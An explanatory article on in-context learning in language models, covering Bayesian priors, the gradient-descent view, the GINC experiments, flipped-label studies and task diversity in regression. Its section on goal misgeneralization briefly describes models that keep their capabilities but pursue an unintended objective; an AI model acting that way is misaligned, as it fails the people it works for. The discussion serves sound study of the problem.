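# Inductive biases of in-context learning and the goals models infer from a few examples

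## In-context learning, priors and what it means to infer a goal

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a user pastes in four sorted product reviews and then a fifth, the model will usually sort the fifth the same way. But the four examples fit many sorting rules, and the one the model follows depends on assumptions it acquired in training. Researchers often describe these assumptions in Bayesian terms, as a prior over possible tasks. The same terms apply to goals, since a user's examples can fit both the goal the user had in mind and some other one.

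### Language models, prompts and examples

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights to lower its log loss on a very large body of text. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work, such as following instructions. Improvements in capability come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. The prompt is the text that the finished model receives in use.

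Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" in 2020, according to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023). They meant that a model receives an instruction, a few demonstrations (worked examples) or both, and then completes further instances of the task just by predicting what comes next. In a standard example from *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" for the model to translate. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that such lists are only a narrow part of in-context learning. They include any learned use of earlier context that improves later predictions. Even models without post-training respond to the bare instruction "Translate English to French", and to a line announcing that a masterful French translator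 is about to speak. The wide definition matters for goals because examples, instructions, roles and records of past actions can all convey a user's goal to a model.

Examples rarely determine a task by themselves. The numbers 2, 4, 8 continue with 16 if each number doubles, and with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Without such a bias, a learner could not predict the next number here.

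Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, measured such a bias in a simple setting. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the output of a linear function with eight unknown coefficients from input-output pairs in the prompt. When the prompt contained fewer than eight pairs, infinitely many linear functions fit them perfectly, but the model's predictions stayed close to those of the function with the smallest coefficients. The training functions had coefficients drawn from a bell curve around zero, so smaller coefficients were more common, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to make the best guess for that population of tasks.

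### Priors, likelihoods and a worked example

Bayesian inference puts numbers on this kind of preference. Let h stand for a hypothesis about the task and D for the demonstrations. The prior p(h) is the weight on the hypothesis before the examples arrive, and the likelihood p(D | h) is the probability of those examples if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the weight afterwards:

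p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) p(h′)

The denominator sums over all hypotheses so that the weights add up to one. Two hypotheses can be compared without computing this sum, because the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the examples are under one hypothesis than under the other.

To label a new input x, a Bayesian predictor does not have to commit itself to one hypothesis. It averages the predictions of all of them, weighted by their posteriors. This average is the posterior predictive:

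p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

Suppose a shop owner wants a model to flag customer emails that ask for a refund. The owner shows it four examples: two angry refund requests, both flagged, and two calm emails about something else, both unflagged. Both "flag refund requests" and "flag angry emails" fit these examples. Suppose the model's prior, restricted to these two rules, gives the anger rule a probability of 0.8 and the refund rule 0.2, and that under either rule 5% of labels are wrong. Each of the four labels then has probability 0.95 under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of the anger rule.

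Now the owner adds a calm refund request that is flagged. Under the refund rule, this label has probability 0.95. Under the anger rule, it could only be a slip, which has probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 19 to 1 against the anger rule, so the odds for that rule become 4 to 19 and its probability falls to 4/23, or about 0.17.

| Examples so far | Odds, anger to refund | Probability of the anger rule | Predicted chance of a flag on a new, calm refund request |
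|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Four that fit both rules | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| The same four and one that separates the rules | 4 : 19 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| The same four and two that separate the rules | 4 : 361 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Demonstrations are underspecified when two or more rules fit them equally well. The outcome then depends on the prior, however many demonstrations there are, so forty more angry refund requests would not have changed it. A stronger prior also takes more evidence to overturn. If the anger rule had started at 0.99, it would still be at 0.84 after one example that separates the rules, and would drop to about 0.22 only after a second.

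*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) studies this contrast empirically by having a model match countries with sports, and companies with people such as their founders. Each prompt held two, four or eight pairs, drawn either from ten ambiguous pairs or from ten identifying ones, while the test questions stayed the same. Identifying pairs gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of pairs rose. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, though with pools of ten pairs some of the difference could come from the particular countries and companies in them.

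### Why training pushes a model towards this predictor

The case for expecting language models to learn something like Bayes' rule, though nobody programs it in, comes from work on meta-learning, the training of systems that can learn new tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) sets out the argument, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) gives a compact version. Each training step clears the model's memory, draws a task τ from a distribution p(τ), generates a sequence from that task, and slightly adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on the sequence. The model never receives the task's identity.

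Consider all the training sequences that open with the same few examples. If 80 in every 100 come from the anger task and 20 from the refund task, those shares are the posterior, and the next label follows the corresponding mixture. Log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so the best available prediction is the posterior predictive. In symbols, let ξ be the probability that the whole mixture of tasks gives to a sequence, and π the model's probability for it. The model's expected extra loss, compared with predicting from ξ itself, is

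E[−log π] − E[−log ξ] = KL(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It reaches zero only when π equals ξ, and the next-token predictions of ξ are exactly the posterior predictive.

Statisticians call such inference "amortized". According to Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network learns the inference rule once, during training, and reuses it for every later prompt in an ordinary pass, with no explicit calculation over a written-down prior. Engineers already use this approach. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced networks that are trained on artificial data sampled from a chosen prior and approximate the posterior predictive distribution orders of magnitude faster than standard statistical methods.

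A transformer can closely match exact Bayesian inference on coin flips. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on binary sequences from coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave it 32 flips, 5 of them ones, had it generate many continuations, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of those shares estimates the model's implicit posterior over the coin's bias. It closely tracked the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. The same method with an empty prompt estimated the model's prior, which was close to the uniform distribution used in training.

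The argument holds exactly only if the network has enough capacity to represent the mixture, training has unlimited data and finds the optimum, and the tasks in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Language models don't strictly meet any of these conditions. Their pretraining text is only implicitly a collection of tasks, drawn from an unspecified distribution, and post-training then changes the weights for purposes other than predicting that text. Genewein and colleagues grant most of this, but reply that models should approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. This reply is weaker for unusual prompts. Expected loss is an average over training sequences, so openings that almost never occur in training contribute almost nothing to it, and a model can have a very low loss even if its predictions after such openings are quite un-Bayesian.

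Genewein and colleagues point out that even an ideal Bayesian predictor cannot infer a task whose prior is exactly zero, because the posterior stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. If such a task calls for behaviour unlike that of any training task, changing the weights may be the only way to produce it.

### Gradient descent on the prompt

The main rival to the Bayesian view focuses on mechanism and compares in-context learning to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly measuring the error and moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Several groups have proposed that a transformer does something similar with the examples in its prompt, adjusting a small temporary model held in its activations. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists this view and the Bayesian one as the two main theoretical perspectives on in-context learning.

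The proposal has a simple mathematical core. Take a linear model with all its coefficients at zero and n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One gradient step of size η on the squared error gives the following prediction for a new input x:

ŷ = (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The prediction is a sum of the example labels, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the new one. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, also compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up their contents, weighted according to the comparison. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) made this resemblance exact by constructing weights that let one layer of simplified (linear) attention perform one gradient step on the prompt's examples. The paper also found that the weights of transformers trained on such problems matched the construction.

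This is all consistent with the Bayesian account, which specifies an answer but not how a network computes it. When coefficients and noise both follow bell curves, the Bayesian prediction uses the coefficients that minimise squared error plus a penalty on their size, which is called ridge regression. Gradient descent on that quantity reaches the same coefficients if it runs for long enough. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) extended this from single predictions to whole distributions in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. They constructed a transformer whose layers use gradient descent to approximate the mean and variance of the posterior predictive distribution, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added.

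Gradient descent and Bayesian inference give different predictions when the descent stops early. Among the transformers Akyürek and colleagues studied, those with a single layer came closest to one gradient step, but even they matched it poorly. Large models matched the Bayesian predictor at every noise level tested. The evidence for gradient descent is weaker in ordinary language models. Zhou and colleagues report studies that found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and different sensitivity to the order of the examples. This dispute is about mechanism, however. A model's predictions show which of two goals it acts on, and the Bayesian description of those predictions can be useful whatever computation produces them.

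### Goals as hypotheses

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if it "can be viewed as solving" the corresponding task, meaning that the model performs the task well there without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, just as four emails were consistent with two rules. To keep the definition from becoming empty, Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the model scores near the optimum on some non-trivial task.

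They define a capability just as practically: a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, is enough to make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in a new setting, three things hold:

- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

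The first condition separates failures of goal from failures of capability. The shop owner's model would have a capability failure if it flagged emails at random or could not tell a refund request from an unrelated complaint. It has a goal failure if it flags every angry email, ignores the calm refund requests, and does the job correctly once the owner writes "flag refund requests", because it could have done what the owner wanted but competently did something else. Shah and colleagues added this condition to an earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues, which covered only reinforcement learning (training by reward) and did not ask whether the model could have pursued the intended goal. Their examples include a few-shot calculator and an imitating agent. The term has kept its core meaning: *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still applies it to agents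 that keep their capabilities in new conditions but pursue the wrong objective.

According to Shah and colleagues, when two settings of a network's weights do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, the model's inductive biases and accidents such as its random starting point determine which one the network ends up with. In a prompt, the demonstrations take the place of the training data and candidate goals take the place of weight settings, so the two-rule calculation applies directly.

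Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a model's predictions are Bayesian at all, what its prior is, and whether that prior matches what the user meant. Answering one does not answer the others. Aswadi and colleagues show that a prediction may reveal little about the prior behind it. Suppose a linear function has two unknown coefficients, and the only example maps the inputs 1 and 1 to the output 1. One prior leads to a posterior centred on coefficients of 0.5 each. Another favours coefficients of zero, and so leads to a posterior split between putting all the weight on the first input and putting it all on the second. For the inputs 1 and −1, both posteriors give an average prediction of zero, but the first concentrates its predictions around zero while the second places them well to either side. A test that compares only average predictions would not distinguish the two.

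A model can reason correctly from an accurate prior and still infer the wrong goal for a particular user. In the email example, the model applied Bayes' rule without error, and its prior of 0.8 on anger might even have accurately reflected how people label emails in its training data. But the shop owner belonged to the other 20%, and the model could not have learned this from the first four examples.

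## A synthetic language with hidden concepts: the first Bayesian account

The meta-learning argument assumes that a model is trained on one task after another, but ordinary pretraining uses documents, few of which look like lists of worked examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explained how in-context learning could still arise from such documents. Most documents keep to one kind of content, so a model that predicts the later sentences well has to infer the kind of document from the earlier ones. A prompt can trigger the same inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Wikipedia biographies often move from a name to a nationality, and a model that has learned this pattern can apply it to the list.

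### Documents with one hidden concept

To make the idea precise, Xie and colleagues replaced natural text with sequences sampled from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step it emits a token that depends on the state, so a reader sees the tokens but not the states.

In this artificial language, a concept θ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The generator draws one concept from a prior p(θ) and uses it to generate a whole document. A prompt also has a single concept, θ*, but it consists of n independent examples followed by an unfinished test example. Each of these n examples has k − 1 input tokens and one output token, and is followed by a delimiter such as a line break.

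A prompt like this is unlikely to occur as a document. A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Standard theorems about Bayesian learning don't cover this case, because they usually assume independent observations from the distribution the learner expects. Xie and colleagues set out to prove that inference can succeed despite the mismatch.

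They assume that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. Its prediction is then the posterior predictive, with an integral in place of a sum because there may be a continuum of concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

By Bayes' rule, p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) p(concept). Dividing everything by the probability of the prompt under its true concept θ* changes no comparison between outputs, and gives

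p(output | prompt) ∝ ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) exp(n · rₙ(θ)) p(θ) dθ

where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a rival concept and the true one, averaged over the examples. For θ* itself it is zero, so the exponential factor is always 1. If it settles at a negative number for a rival, that rival's factor shrinks exponentially. At −0.1 per example, the factor is about 0.37 after 10 examples and 0.002 after 64. Once every rival has faded, the model predicts as if it knew the concept, although it has only averaged over all of them.

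### When the posterior settles on the right concept

Each example adds evidence for θ*, but the unnatural jumps between examples can add misleading evidence for a rival. Xie and colleagues call the true concept distinguishable if, for every rival θ,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the k tokens of an example, how far the rival's next-token predictions are from the prompt's. The right side has two error terms, one for examples that begin where documents rarely begin and one for delimiters that are more likely under some concepts than others. Under this condition, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

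Longer examples help, since the left side grows with k and the right side does not. The inputs also provide evidence, because a list of names suggests a biography before any nationality appears. Xie and colleagues tested whether longer examples help GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. Accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones, a difference in the predicted direction but too small to be strong evidence.

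*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* similarly weighs evidence against mismatch for instructions unlike those in pretraining. When deviations vary from example to example, as with changing typos or the habits of several annotators, the mismatch can accumulate. The model then converges on the task only if the evidence grows faster than the mismatch.

When a rival concept can't be distinguished from the true one, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result under additional assumptions. The remaining error is small and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, because the two concepts make similar predictions. But Xie and colleagues draw the test input in the same way as the examples. If every refund request in the shop owner's prompt is angry, "flag refund requests" and "flag angry emails" are indistinguishable, and either rule works on similar emails. The theorem gives no guarantee for a calm refund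 request, which only the first rule would flag.

### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues then built a dataset, GINC, to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. It mixes five equally likely concepts and contains 1,000 training documents, or about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and the pair determines the token. The concept determines how properties follow one another, as nationality follows name. The test prompts had 0 to 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, with 2,500 prompts for each combination of example count and length.

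They trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary. Both types learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table gives results for 64 examples of 10 tokens, with vocabularies of 50 and 150 tokens. Loss is the pretraining loss on held-out documents.

| Model | Parameters | Loss (50 tokens) | Accuracy (50 tokens) | Loss (150 tokens) | Accuracy (150 tokens) |
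|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% | 1.45 | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% | 1.28 | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% | 1.28 | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% | 1.31 | 99.2% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss. The evidence for this is thin because the 95% intervals overlap (81.2 ± 7.1 and 84.7 ± 3.4) and the advantage disappears with the larger vocabulary. The LSTM is a clearer example. With the smaller vocabulary, its loss was slightly worse than that of the big transformers, but it was 11 points more accurate than the best of them. Two models can predict documents about equally well and still differ on prompts, because prompts are rare as documents and so hardly affect the loss. Xie and colleagues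 suggest that the LSTM did well because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model, which would make its advantage a case of inductive bias.

In three variations, in-context learning failed:

- When all the training documents came from a single concept, more examples brought no improvement.
- Training on random transitions, which showed the model every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, did not produce in-context learning either.
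- A model trained on the usual five concepts could not pick up five new ones from prompts.

The first two failures support the claim that the mixture of concepts matters, not just exposure to varied sequences. The third also fits the theory, because the five new concepts had a prior of zero.

Transformers trained on GINC also showed two oddities seen in GPT-3. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tested the smallest transformer on all 24 orders of each. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. This is evidence against Bayesian updating only if order carries no information, and in a hidden Markov model it can carry some. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few, then recovered as more were added. They hypothesize that the unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy until the examples provide enough evidence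 to outweigh its effect.

### Random and flipped labels

If demonstrations mainly help a model identify a task it already knows, wrong labels should do limited harm, because the inputs, the label words and the layout still identify the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 26 datasets in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each in two ways, and usually gave 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

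Other changes lowered performance more. Taking the example inputs from unrelated text reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help the model locate a task whose input-label relation it already knows from pretraining. They also noted exceptions, the largest being a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentences from financial news.

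But random labels are a weak test. Suppose a Bayesian predictor compares the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" with the reverse, and assumes that 5% of labels are wrong. Each correct label favours the ordinary meanings by 19 to 1, and each incorrect label favours the reverse by the same ratio. With eight correct and eight incorrect labels, the evidence cancels out, so the predictor's answers depend on its prior and look as if it had ignored the labels.

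Consistently flipped labels are more revealing, since all the examples then support the same rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was flipped. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance.

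A strong prior alone can hardly explain why the small models kept predicting the ordinary labels. With two classes, they saw 32 flipped labels. Even for a predictor that expected 40% of labels to be wrong, those labels would be more than 400,000 times as likely under the flipped rule as under the ordinary one. Either the small models gave the flipped rule almost no prior weight, or they did not fully use the pairing of inputs with labels.

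Post-training also affects whether models follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions (trained further on tasks phrased as instructions). With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM never fell clearly below chance. Flan-PaLM was better, however, at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn new mappings, but had increased their reliance on what words already mean even more. This need not hold for every kind of tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and did follow flipped labels.

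Later work shows that familiar words have a persistent but not absolute influence on models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse, even with the longest prompts tested. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples cannot override what label words mean. That conclusion rests partly on an "override rate" of zero, but this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its opposite. No prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

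On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With the flipped examples, the model no longer followed the labels' ordinary meaning, but it had not adopted the reverse. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model did learn flipped sentiment labels when given enough examples, though it needed substantially more than it needed to adopt a persona.

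The ability is not specific to transformers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models built on state-space layers, which carry a running summary much as LSTMs do, also learned flipped labels. Models with standard attention improved most with additional examples.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that each side of this debate had identified a real effect. In task recognition, a model identifies the task from the inputs and labels without using how they are paired, and applies what it knows from pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from the pairs. When the labels are random, the model can use only task recognition. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the label words with arbitrary numbers,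 letters or symbols.

Across 16 datasets and three model families, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, while accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary, correct labels. The small models in the earlier experiments could recognise tasks but hardly learn them, which explains much of the disagreement.

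*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the units through which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. The paper ranked the heads of Llama3-8B by how strongly each pushed the output towards the set of labels in use (recognition) or towards the right label within that set (learning). Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The two abilities may also interfere with each other during pretraining. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that stronger competition between them was associated with worse in-context learning.

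*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) uses related evidence to argue against the Bayesian account. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters saw eight examples that all had the label "cat", and then a description of a dog. At most 12% of the answers favoured "dog". Liu grants that eight identical labels are Bayesian evidence for a task with a constant answer, but bases the objection on a second experiment, in which the labels were varied nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat these as uninformative and fall back on "dog". The models instead put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

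This is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight nonsense labels in a row are strong evidence that the next label will be one of the nonsense words, even though they give little indication of which one. A Bayesian predictor with even a modest prior that answers come from this list would behave similarly. Liu's result does count against a narrower theory in which the only possible concepts are familiar tasks with their usual labels.

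Recent large models still show both abilities. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four frontier vision-language models. All four learned arbitrary class names from the prompt, with accuracies of 0.50 to 0.89 after eight examples. But with ordinary class names, the accuracy of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 0.88 with no examples to 0.12 with four, before partly recovering. A few examples can therefore lower the accuracy of a much stronger model, as they did for GPT-3 and the GINC transformer, even if that model can learn a new mapping.

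In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) had models including GPT-6.1 Sol predict properties of short protein-like chains. They concluded that language models use both the examples and their knowledge from pretraining. They also warned that this knowledge may bias predictions towards relationships already established in the literature, which is a drawback for anyone looking for exceptions.

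The evidence for two separable abilities is good, but it does not settle whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. The answer depends on how rich the model's set of concepts is. If it includes "sort by sentiment, with any two words as labels", then inferring that "foo" means positive is ordinary Bayesian inference within a known concept.

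### Making the model extract the task

Xie and colleagues' integral combines the probability of each concept given the prompt with the prediction that follows from each concept. A model could infer the concept well but predict badly from it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, separated the two steps by changing the architecture. An ordinary transformer can attend directly to the examples when answering a new question, so it can answer by comparing the question with similar examples, without working out the underlying task. In their "explicit" version, one network had to compress the examples into a short vector, and a second network answered the question from that vector alone.

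They trained both versions from scratch on regression, classification, visual puzzles and a dataset of gene experiments, among other tasks. To test them outside the training distribution, they drew regression and classification questions from a range three times as wide, and combined familiar parts of the reasoning tasks in new ways. The explicit version brought no significant benefit, although they had expected it to generalise better. In regression, both versions became much worse outside the training range, and the explicit one declined slightly more.

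In most tasks, a simple linear readout could recover the true task variables from the compressed vector, and training the model directly to encode them brought almost no improvement, so the vector was not limiting performance. Performance outside the training distribution improved substantially only when Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the correct formula. For linear regression, this formula multiplies each input by its inferred coefficient and adds the results. Nonlinear regression was an exception, probably because its many task variables are too hard to infer from the examples.

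These were small networks trained on artificial problems, so the result may not carry over to large language models. But it does show that inferring the right task is not enough for good behaviour in new situations. Similarly, a model might identify its user's goal from the examples and still act badly on an unusual case because it never learned what the goal requires there. This would be a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization, under Shah and colleagues' definition.

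### A fixed set of concepts and an unknown prior

Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept belongs to a fixed set from the pretraining data. Experiments that control the number of training tasks can test whether transformers can learn tasks outside such a set. The transformers in GINC could not learn such tasks, but they were trained on only five concepts, which does little to encourage more general learning.

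The theory also does not specify the prior of a real model. Xie and colleagues chose the prior in GINC, giving each concept a probability of one fifth. Nobody has a list of concepts for GPT-3 or its successors, let alone their prior probabilities. The main theorem holds without this information because, with unlimited examples and distinguishable concepts, any positive prior on the right concept leads to the same answer. With only four ambiguous emails in the prompt, however, the prior determines which goal the model follows.

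## Linear regression with a limited stock of training tasks

The transformers that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts could not learn new ones from a prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* to find out when a transformer can learn a task it was not trained on. They chose linear regression because it has exact formulas for the best predictions, both when every task is assumed to be a training task and when tasks are assumed to be new.

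### Two optimal estimators

Each task is a vector w of eight coefficients. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, in which x is a random vector of eight numbers and

y = w · x + noise

with a noise variance σ² of 0.25. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M coefficient vectors from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate, and kept this list fixed. Each training sequence used a random vector from the list with new inputs and new noise. The network therefore never saw the same sequence twice, but it kept meeting the same M tasks. M is the task diversity. To test the network on new tasks, they drew further vectors from the same bell curve.

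A Bayesian predictor that knows the list gives each vector on it a prior of 1/M and everything else a prior of zero. Its estimate of the coefficients is an average of the listed vectors, weighted by their posteriors:

ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where πᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. The weight it gives each listed vector falls exponentially with that vector's total squared error on the examples. The network trains on squared error, so no predictor has a lower expected training loss than dMMSE.

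A Bayesian predictor that knows only the bell curve uses ridge regression instead:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y contains their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, where the bell curve peaks. Ridge regression is the best estimator for new tasks.

The predictions of dMMSE and ridge can differ sharply. Suppose there is a single coefficient, the only known tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the prompt contains one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.6. The known tasks miss this output by 0.4 and 1.6, so their weights are proportional to exp(−0.16/0.5) ≈ 0.726 and exp(−2.56/0.5) ≈ 0.006, which normalize to about 0.992 and 0.008. For another input of 1, dMMSE predicts 0.992 − 0.008 ≈ 0.98, while ridge predicts 0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48.

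dMMSE is almost exactly right if the true coefficient is 1 and noise lowered the output. But if the true coefficient is 0.6, further examples only make dMMSE give more weight to the wrong task. The table shows this for a prompt that repeats the same example.

| Examples with x = 1, y = 0.6 | dMMSE prediction | Ridge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

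### A threshold in task diversity

The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks on the list, its error closely followed dMMSE's. It did very well on listed tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. As the list grew, the network's error on new tasks approached ridge's much faster than dMMSE's did. With 2¹⁵ tasks, the network matched ridge even on new tasks halfway between two listed ones, where dMMSE still did badly.

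A gradual change like this could mean that the network had too little training to learn a long list, in which case more training should bring it closer to dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues therefore doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences without adding tasks. For lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the network away from ridge. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and above this threshold more data brought the network closer to ridge. The threshold was the same when they trained for twice as many steps instead of using larger batches.

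The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, so it grew about in proportion to the number of coefficients. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible coefficients grows much faster, at an exponential rate. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the network less accurate. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Making that network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main network had no effect. Up to a point, then, a network with more capacity needs more training tasks before it stops specialising in them.

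### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

According to the meta-learning argument, training should push the network towards dMMSE, the Bayesian predictor for the list of training tasks. But when the number of training tasks is above the threshold, the trained network has a higher training loss than dMMSE, and more data brings its predictions closer to those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference with the pretraining tasks as the prior cannot explain how the network learns new tasks.

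A simpler explanation would be that the network has learned the list of training tasks but stores each one imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each task on dMMSE's list with a small cloud of nearby tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this blurred version of dMMSE.

But ridge regression is also the exact Bayesian estimator for a Gaussian prior. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks above the threshold learned the best estimator for that distribution. The networks had apparently inferred the full distribution of tasks from the sample they were trained on. They are therefore "non-Bayesian" only if the prior has to be the list of training tasks.

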